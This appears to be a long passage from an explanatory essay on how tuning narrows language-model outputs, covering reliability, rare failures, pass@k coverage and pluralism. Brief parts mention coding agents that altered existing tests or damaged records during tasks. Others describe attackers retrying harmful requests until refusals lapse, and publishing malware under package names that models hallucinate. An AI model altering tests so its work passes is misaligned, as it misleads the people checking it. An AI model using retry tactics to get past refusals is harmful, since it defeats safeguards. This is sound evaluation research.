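Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain one kind of robustness that tuned models do tend to have. They measure the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each step. Across Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tuning reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, supervised fine-tuning caused a larger drop than DPO (42 per cent against 21), but in the 13-billion-parameter version DPO caused the larger drop.

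Changing the temperature or top-p has little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability. If the most likely token has a probability of 97 per cent and the only alternative has 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the first to 99.7 per cent. If four tokens have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the same change raises the most likely to 49 per cent and halves the probability of the least likely.

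To test this, Yang and colleagues gave models science and maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared a common setting (temperature 0.6, with the least likely tokens removed) with a looser one (temperature 1, with every token available).

| Model | Accuracy, common setting | Accuracy, looser setting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
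| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

The 70B pair is good evidence that the narrower model is more reliable. Both models were about equally accurate at the common setting, so the tuned model's smaller loss wasn't simply due to greater knowledge. It was less likely to pick a bad token when the software allowed one. The 8B pair is a reason not to generalise from this result. Yang and colleagues say that tuned models typically lose less than 10 per cent, but the tuned 8B model lost 20 per cent, slightly more than the 70B base model did. Size seems to matter about as much as tuning here.

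Robustness to settings is a modest kind of reliability. Even at its best setting, the tuned 70B model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong, and a user can't correct those answers by adjusting the temperature.

A low branching factor may not last when something unexpected happens. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and tuned models, then fell again as generation continued. In another test, an agent's branching factor was higher after a message that part of its plan was no longer possible than after a message that everything was going to plan, although the difference was smaller in more heavily tuned models. Narrowness on tidy prompts doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave predictably when a tool breaks or a customer changes their mind, so evaluators have to test those situations separately.

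### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two agent benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so much of the remaining variation came from the hardware and servers. Their consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

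A model that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1, so a model that always fails could get a perfect score. That makes sense for a measure that separates consistency from accuracy, but showing that a narrower model is more reliable requires measuring both. The models Rabanser and colleagues tested scored low on consistency anyway. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

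They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording. Most models handled simulated tool failures and changed data formats well, but sensitivity to rewording varied widely among models. A model that recovers from a broken tool can still fail because a user wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Dividing one average by another can hide some of the model's sensitivity to wording. If a paraphrase fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, accuracy stays the same and the model scores as perfectly robust. Counting the tasks whose outcome changes would catch this. The check is especially useful for a narrow model, which may consistently give one answer to one wording and a different answer to another. janus saw something similar with text-davinci-002, whose most frequent choice of random number changed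 with the wording of the request.

Refusals are a good test case for reliability because a single lapse can matter. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made in sampling). Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

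Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. With the temperature fixed, the share was 5 to 12 per cent at 0 and 13 to 24 per cent at 1. Some of these changes are labelling errors by the judge model, since two judge models agreed on only 89 per cent of the responses that both labelled. Even so, an evaluator who tests each request only once will misjudge some of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from many responses 92.5 per cent of the time, so about one request in 13 would get the wrong verdict.

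Decisions to refuse were least consistent for borderline requests, especially those for copyrighted text. Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent of the four models and also refused the least, so a model can be consistent without being cautious. Larsen didn't test any base models, so these results can't show whether tuning made refusals more consistent. They do show that a tuned model can still be inconsistent on decisions its developers probably wanted to settle.

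### Why low entropy does not rule out rare failures

Each output contributes to entropy in proportion to its probability, so a very rare output contributes very little. Suppose a model gives one good answer 999 times in 1,000 and a disastrous one the remaining time. Its entropy is

−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011 bits

Suppose a model gives the same ordinary answer 99.9% of the time and a disastrous one 0.1% of the time. Ignoring differences in wording, its entropy is about 0.011 bits, and it would be zero without the disastrous answer. No practical measurement of entropy would reveal that difference, particularly when the wording of an ordinary answer contributes dozens of bits. Yet a company that calls this model a million times should expect about 1,000 disastrous answers.

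| Failure rate | Entropy added (bits) | Expected failures in a million calls | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 100 | about 30,000 |

The less reliable of two models can even have the lower entropy. A model that chooses evenly among 20 good answers and never fails has an entropy of 4.3 bits, nearly 400 times that of the model that occasionally fails disastrously.

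Counting failures works better, but it takes a lot of samples. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 samples, that chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So 300 samples without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. When no sample fails, dividing 3 by the number of samples gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

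Agent tests are often much smaller than that. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) counted how often agents damaged business records during routine office tasks. On some tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did no damage in 16 runs, but the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the damage rate was still 20.6 per cent. On another task, it did damage in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have had an 84 per cent chance of showing no damage.

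The failure rate an evaluator can rule out also depends on how they spread samples across prompts. Three hundred samples from one prompt bound the failure rate only for that prompt. One sample from each of 300 prompts bounds the average rate across similar prompts, but the model could still fail every time on one prompt in 200. This matters more for narrow models, because when a model nearly always gives the same answer to a prompt, a second sample adds almost no information about how it behaves on other prompts. An evaluator with a fixed budget should use most of it on different prompts and paraphrases, and the rest on repeated runs of the riskiest ones.

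### When every sample repeats the same mistake

People often use disagreement between samples as a sign that a model is uncertain. They ask it the same question ten times, trust the answer if all ten agree and check it if they don't. This works when a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones, as they may when it is guessing.

Narrowing can make agreement between repeated answers useless as a sign of correctness, even if accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a tuned model is right on 80 per cent of questions and gives the same answer to a question all ten times, whether right or wrong. After ten matching answers, the chance of an error is still 20 per cent, the same as after one. Voting can't improve this model's accuracy because all ten answers are identical. In the Olmo 3 study, majority voting slightly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

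In the main experiment of *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had a tuned model answer 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each, then grouped the answers by overlap in wording. On 40 per cent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. When Liu grouped them by embedding distance instead, the figure was 79 per cent. On these questions, disagreement is zero whether the answers are right or wrong, so it predicts correctness no better than chance.

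Liu also compared models before and after tuning. All ten answers fell into one group on 1 per cent of questions for the Qwen3-14B base model and on 28.5 per cent for its tuned version. This large change isn't typical of the other models in the preprint. The rate was 5.5 per cent for a tuned Llama 3.2 3B, 1 per cent for a tuned Mistral 7B and 0.5 per cent for Tulu 3, whose developers used DPO followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Disagreement between samples may still help predict errors for some tuned models, which an evaluator can check using questions with known answers.

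Liu blames DPO because, in one line of models, the rate rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to 4 per cent after DPO. These changes are small and come from a single line, and supervised fine-tuning did most of the narrowing in both fully tuned Olmo 3 lines. The evidence that the level of agreement can stop indicating doubt is much stronger than the evidence about which stage is responsible.

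Even when a model gives the same answer every time, its token probabilities can still show uncertainty. On the TruthfulQA questions with ten matching answers, a score based on token entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On GSM8K's maths problems, the figure was 72 per cent, and accepting only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent. Token entropy is therefore helpful in maths but a poor guide to factual errors that a model repeats every time.

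Another test is to ask the model how confident it is. A model is calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated. A tuned model can therefore give the same answer every time and still express useful doubt about it, like the assistant that always answers "probably". But a model that is right on 80 per cent of questions and reports 80 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The study also found that, on general assistant tasks, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

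Stable errors affect agents as well as question answering. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports that failures on one class of task kept recurring. The best agent got about 11 per cent of those tasks right on all three attempts, and 11 of the 13 agents got none right that consistently. Retrying can help when a failure is due to chance, but it does little when the model makes the same mistake every time.

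### Predictable outputs as a security weakness

A repeated mistake can also help an attacker. Coding assistants sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. If an assistant keeps inventing the same name, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it. If two assistants each invent a package in 1 per cent of a million requests, an accuracy test would give them the same score. But if the first invents 10,000 different names and the second invents the same name half the time, an attacker who publishes under one name reaches one user of the first assistant and can reach 5,000 users of the second.

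Passwords raise the same problem because they have to be hard to guess. A program that picks each of 12 characters at random from the 94 on a standard keyboard produces passwords with about 79 bits of entropy. Suppose a language model does this 90 per cent of the time and gives one fixed password the other 10 per cent. Its entropy is still about 71 bits, which looks very secure, but an attacker who knows the fixed password gets in on the first guess one time in ten. Such behaviour is plausible, since text-davinci-002 heavily favoured a single number when asked for a random one.

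Yang and colleagues' results also hint that tuned models are poor sources of randomness. Given a prompt of random characters, the base models had a branching factor about ten times that of the tuned models. Over ten tokens, this is a loss of about 33 bits. A tuned model might respond to gibberish by asking what the user meant, so the figure doesn't measure the strength of generated passwords. Still, asking a tuned model for something random doesn't guarantee that its output will be unpredictable.

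Varied outputs also create a security risk. If a model complies with a harmful request in 5 per cent of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of success. Larsen notes that attackers could exploit unstable refusals in this way. A defender therefore wants a narrow model, provided that it consistently refuses such requests.

### Checking outputs instead of varying them

Where an easy and accurate check exists, checking a model's outputs seems a better response to the security examples than making the outputs more varied. An assistant that invents 10,000 different packages still breaks 10,000 installations. Comparing every name with a list of approved packages catches the invented ones whether or not they repeat. For passwords, an operating system's random number generator is a better source than any language model. Checking also helps with rare failures, since a check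 that catches 90 per cent of them reduces 1,000 failures in a million calls to 100.

However, the check has to cover what the agent changed. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database, so a check on the agent's final message would have passed them. Their test compares the resulting records with the task's requirements and checks for unwanted changes elsewhere. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 80 of 3,495 runs scored zero for breaking a basic condition, such as the requirement to leave the project's existing tests unaltered. A developer who checked only that the tests passed might have accepted some of that work.

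*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes reporting verifier coverage, the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines. An organisation that believes it checks everything can use this number to test that belief, but the number doesn't measure how good the checks are. For example, a second copy of the same model, used as a checker, may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. This risk is considerable with a narrow model, because it makes the same mistakes consistently.

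A check also doesn't supply a better answer when it rejects one, so if the model then repeats itself, the user still doesn't have a right answer. Results from Vrdoljak and colleagues give a sense of how much variety helps when answers can be checked. Counting only the best of five runs on each task, as a user with a perfect checker could, raises GPT-6 Astra's score from 63.7 to 71.4 per cent and the less consistent Claude Opus 5.5's from 67.3 to 80.9. Without a checker, the two models score almost the same, and GPT-6 Astra may be the better choice because it is more consistent.

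## Testing coverage by repeated sampling on checkable tasks

A user who can check answers automatically needs only one success among many attempts. To test coverage, an evaluator samples many answers to each problem and looks for problems that the base model solves at least once and the tuned model never solves. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where a program can mark thousands of answers.

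### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, so they draw n samples (at least k), count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C counts combinations, as in the estimate of pass^k, so the fraction is the share of all sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. Substituting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula instead underestimates pass@k on average.

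As k grows, pass@k depends less on how often a model solves a problem and more on whether it can solve it at all. At k = 256, a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time scores 92 per cent, nearly as much as one it always solves. So if tuning raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256, the model now solves some problems more reliably, but its success rate on others has dropped to about 1 per cent or less.

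Suppose a tuned model solves each of eight problems with probability 0.95 and never solves two others. Its base model solves each of the ten with probability 0.5.

| Measure | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| pass@2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| pass@3 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| pass@16 | 0.80 | nearly 1.00 |
| pass^4 (all four attempts succeed) | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Someone who will read only one answer and can't easily check it should choose the tuned model. A programmer who can run sixteen attempts through a thorough set of tests and keep whichever passes should choose the base model. If both models are available, the programmer could try the tuned model twice on each problem and use the base model only for problems where both attempts fail.

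The two models differ in how evenly their successes are spread across the problems. Pass@2 is exactly 1 − (m² + v), where m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rates across problems. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an upper bound on pass@k for larger k. Tuning that makes a model nearly certain on every problem, whether its answer is right or wrong, lowers m but raises v.

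Pass@k counts solved problems regardless of how many different solutions the model finds, so it can stay high even when the model loses valid answers. A model that now uses only one method still scores perfectly if that method works. When pass@k falls at large k, the loss is severe, because on some problems the model still produces wrong answers but no longer produces the correct one.

### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

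In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this test to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. They used six benchmarks and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem, at a temperature of 0.6 for every model.

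The tuned models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths questions, the 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition, the 7B base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

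Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures. The starting models in those comparisons had already been fine-tuned, so the results show the effect of reinforcement learning, not the total loss since the base model. In one listed block of about 50 programming problems, the model no longer solved four that it had solved before, and it solved one that it previously hadn't.

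They also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set and tested it during training. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
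| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the 821 held-out problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, a net loss of about 43 problems. It fell even on the training problems. By step 150, over 80 per cent of the held-out gain in pass@1 had occurred, but only about 15 per cent of the loss in pass@256.

Yue and colleagues' own data don't fully support their claim that base models outperform trained ones at large k on every benchmark. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six beat it on MATH500. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that a short training run doesn't necessarily reduce coverage.

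Low entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, another result that the optimum formula doesn't predict.

Supervised fine-tuning can cause a similar loss. Dang and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, for ten passes through a set of rephrased maths problems. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. The Qwen model's pass@8 fell from 76.0 per cent at its best checkpoint to 73.7 per cent at the last. The Gemma model's repeated attempts also contained fewer different final answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic.

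Much of the shortfall came from repetition. At the last checkpoint, the Qwen model's eight most probable different answers would have included the correct one on 87.8 per cent of problems, compared with 73.7 per cent for eight ordinary samples. The correct answer often still had a fair probability, but the samples kept landing on the same few guesses. (Nobody could use this trick cheaply, since it takes many samples to find out which answers are most probable.)

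### Why training loses problems the model could solve

The loss is puzzling in theory. If all correct answers earn the same reward, then under the formula for the optimum, rare correct answers become more likely, so pass@k should rise on every problem the starting model can solve.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to continued training on problems that the model already solves. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can still raise pass@1, but pass@256 has almost no room to rise. The training also keeps concentrating probability on the solutions that the model already favours.

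To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes, or epochs, through about 7,500 maths problems. The share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16 to 64 per cent. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The last three quarters of the training therefore barely improved reliability and reduced coverage considerably, which fits the timing in Yue and colleagues' run.

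Yuan and colleagues also argue that a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls. They tracked 976 held-out problems, of which the base model had solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed, but failed to solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts could easily fail every attempt if the test were repeated. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if the success rate hadn't changed, five successes would all fall in one particular evaluation only about 3 per cent of the time. Counting only changes with at least five successes leaves 3 problems gained and 32 lost. This is good evidence of lost coverage but weak evidence that the final model had learned to solve new problems. More problems became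 solvable at some point during training, but most of those gains were also weak or temporary.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains more directly why the theory fails. If the correct solution to a problem has a probability of 1 per cent, eight attempts will all miss it 92 per cent of the time. GRPO, the algorithm in many of these experiments, scores each attempt against the average of its group, so a problem gives no training signal when all eight attempts fail. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the weights that all problems share, which can make the rare solution even less likely before training has ever rewarded it. Zhou reports that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model solved less than 10 per cent of the time but could solve with many attempts.

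### Training that kept or raised pass@k

Yuan and colleagues tried both stopping earlier and training on different problems, which should help if the overtraining explanation is right. The table again gives pass@1 and pass@256. All three tuned models were trained with a method that gives correct attempts less weight than incorrect ones.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
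| Base | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Tuned for 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Trained mostly on rarely solved problems | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

The last model gained 8 to 13 points of pass@1 on the three larger benchmarks and matched the base model's pass@256 to within half a point. This shows that reliability can rise without reducing coverage. The evidence that coverage can grow is weaker, because the only clear rise is on AIME 2025, where the ten-point gain represents three problems out of 30. Each method had only one training run.

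Zhou's method does nearly the reverse. It trains normally on problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the tuned model close to the base model on the rest. Zhou reports better pass@1 and better pass@k at large k than with ordinary GRPO over three training runs. Both methods reportedly improve coverage, although one concentrates its updates on the hard problems and Zhou's excludes them from ordinary training. Researchers probably don't yet understand the mechanism well enough to say which part of each method is responsible for the improvement.

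Learning from a stronger model can extend coverage more clearly. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model fine-tuned on worked solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k. Dang and colleagues found no fall in pass@k when they trained a 7B model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, although its growth slowed at 16 and 32 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore widen or narrow coverage, depending partly on whether its examples contain solutions that the model wouldn't have found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a model a teacher's help on a few problems just out of reach, then continues with reinforcement learning. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

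Some models trained without a teacher stay ahead of their starting points. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had undergone reinforcement learning kept a clear lead up to k = 16, the largest value tested. That is too few attempts to rule out a later crossover. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual questions up to k = 256. The tuned models had a substantial lead up to 64 attempts, after which it narrowed. The paper's explanation is that training made facts the model already knew easier to recall. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that reported statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on programming problems.

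Liu and colleagues (2025), whose paper Wen and colleagues also discuss, suggest that earlier experiments trained for too few steps and in too few subjects for a model to discover anything new. This and the overtraining account could both be right, because twenty passes through the same 7,500 maths problems are very different from a long run on a wide range of tasks. However, the evidence for longer training is mixed, since Liu and colleagues saw new patterns of reasoning but also a loss in pass@k.

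### Lucky guesses and wrong reasoning

A base model's success at large k might be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues tried to remove problems the base model could guess by asking it to answer without any reasoning and discarding those it occasionally got right. The base model still overtook the tuned one on the 18 of 30 AIME 2024 problems that remained. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

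Even without guessing, a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6. These small samples contain no evidence that the base model relied more on faulty reasoning.

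Wen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used a language model to judge the reasoning and compared Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the tuned model led on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024.

This seriously challenges the maths results, though it depends on the judge. Suppose the base model finds one sound solution in 1,024 attempts and the tuned model finds 300. If the judge wrongly rejects one sound solution in ten, the base model has a 10 per cent chance of losing credit, while the tuned model has almost none. Wen and colleagues also require the reasoning to be complete, which counts against a model that skips steps. They checked the judge by hand and found it reliable, but a fair test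 would have people read the base model's rare successes.

When Yuan and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of the usual pass@1 gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from learning where to put the answer.

### How many attempts are worth paying for

Few people would pay for 256 attempts at one problem. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, so 256 attempts could use about 4 million tokens. If only one attempt were correct, many users would also have no way to identify it, and majority voting would probably discard it.

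But the crossover sometimes comes much earlier. In Yuan and colleagues' MATH-500 results, a model trained with standard GRPO was slightly ahead of the base model at four attempts (84.6 against 83.8 per cent) and behind at eight (86.6 against 88.2). Eight attempts are practical with a free checker. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a tuned Qwen3 14B was ahead at 16 attempts and behind at 64, scoring 0.633 against 0.667. Those scores equal 19 and 20 out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, the models differed by one problem at 64 attempts.

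Results at large k also matter to developers who plan more training, because reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model produces. Dang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved pass@1 slowly when it began from their last, narrowest checkpoint. An evaluator choosing a finished model can instead compare the curves at the number of attempts users will make.

### Contaminated benchmarks

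A model may solve a problem because its training data contained the answer. If the answer was in the pretraining data, the base model may recall it once in a few hundred attempts, which makes its coverage look better than it is. Overlap with the tuning data favours the tuned model instead. Karouzos and colleagues found that 7 to 30 per cent of the test material in six of their 15 tasks overlapped with Olmo 3's tuning data. Two of those six tasks use problems from MATH, which is also the source of MATH-500.

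Newer problems reduce this risk. Yue and colleagues' programming tests included 279 problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, and the crossover appeared there too. On AIME 2025, Yuan and colleagues' GRPO model scored 46.7 per cent at k = 256 and the base model scored 53.3 per cent, a difference of only two problems. The results on newer problems agree with those on older benchmarks, but the evidence is weaker, at least in maths.

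### From checkable rewards to preference tuning

In most of these experiments a program assigned the rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning. A program rewards every correct answer equally, while human raters may prefer some valid answers to others, which could make the model lose more valid answers. But preference tuning may change the model less because it often includes a KL penalty, which Yuan and colleagues did not use. The effect of losing answers may also differ. A model that loses the correct answer to a maths problem is left with wrong ones, but a model asked for gift ideas could lose most of the valid answers and still never give a bad one.

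Olmo 3 comes closer because two of its lines include DPO. But all 13 models solved nearly every GSM8K problem within 16 attempts, so that benchmark can hardly show a loss of coverage.

Someone judging a preference-tuned model can run the test on checkable problems from its intended use, choosing ones that the base model solves only occasionally. With 256 samples per problem from each model, the most informative result is the number of problems that the base model solved at least five times and the tuned model never solved, compared with the number for which the reverse is true. The test is worth repeating at a temperature of 1, since the usual 0.6 makes rare solutions rarer in both models.

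## Testing coverage on open and contested questions

Prompts such as "write a slogan for my bakery" or "should the city ban cars from its centre?" have no answer key. Almost any sensible answer would pass, so pass@k would be close to 100 per cent for any decent model. A slogan is also of little use to a bakery if a thousand others receive the same one, whereas a correct proof stays correct however many people receive it. An evaluator therefore has to compare the model's answers with what people think or would write, and examine the answers across all users as well as individually.

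### Three senses of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* adds a third sense, steerable pluralism, to Overton and distributional pluralism. Suppose 60 per cent of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre and 40 per cent don't. A model could answer the question about the ban in three ways:

- **Overton:** it gives one reply that sets out the reasonable views, including cleaner air, safer streets, lost trade and access for disabled people.
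- **Steerable:** it follows a requested view, so a user who asks for a shopkeeper's case against the ban gets one, and so does a user who asks for a cyclist's case in favour.
- **Distributional:** when a hundred users ask for a plain yes or no, about 60 get "yes" and 40 get "no".

The distributional model is useful for simulating a survey but poorly suited to giving advice. If each resident asks once, an average of 52 in 100 get the answer they agree with (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always outputs "yes" would match 60 of them, and one balanced reply could include everyone's view.

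Each sense also has its own weakness. According to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, an Overton model can present a fringe view as if it had equal support, a steerable model can stereotype the group it is steered to represent, and a distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. Someone also has to choose the population a distributional model should match, and for a general chatbot there is no obvious choice.

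### Covering both sides but always choosing one

Tuning can increase Overton pluralism while reducing distributional pluralism, as Lake and colleagues' "both" answers suggested. A tuned model might explain both sides of the car ban in every full reply but always say "yes" when a user insists on a one-word answer.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* measures the distributional loss by comparing base and tuned models' answers with people's survey answers from the United States and Japan. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge.

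| Model | Distance from US answers, base → tuned | Distance from Japanese answers, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

Every tuned model was further from both the American and Japanese publics than its base model was. The same thing happened on a personality questionnaire, except with GPT-3, where the researchers couldn't confirm that one version was tuned from the other. But the base models weren't good stand-ins for people either. The American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from each country's answers.

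Recent models also combine broad explanations with fixed decisions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. They gave each dilemma to 12 models, ten times each at a temperature of 1, and once to 25 physicians. The models' explanations mentioned 86 per cent of the relevant values on average, counting both sides equally. Yet 11 of the 12 models had a median decision entropy of zero, while the physicians' median was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. When the prompt no longer told them to choose, about 99 per cent of their responses still recommended one option.

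The comparison is a little unfair, since a single physician who answered ten times might be just as consistent. A model that replaces one doctor may therefore be no more consistent than that doctor, but if a whole hospital system relies on one model, the same priorities are applied to every patient. Four of the models gave autonomy (respect for the patient's wishes) between 6 and 13 per cent of the weight among four medical values, while the physicians as a group gave it 44 per cent. Chandak and colleagues did not test base models, so their results can't show whether tuning produced this consistency.

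### How many people feel that an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built the most direct test of Overton pluralism. Their 60 questions include 45 from PRISM, the set of conversations on which the tuned Olmo 3 models' outputs narrowed sharply. Each of the 1,208 US participants took three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well one answer from each of eight tuned models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint.

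An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". A model's score on a question is

viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

and its overall score is the average over questions. For example, a question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each group by its size and would give about 0.66.

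The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The table compares their average with two reference points.

| | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, in the weighted version) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering every viewpoint that any of the eight models covers | 0.69 | 0.77 |

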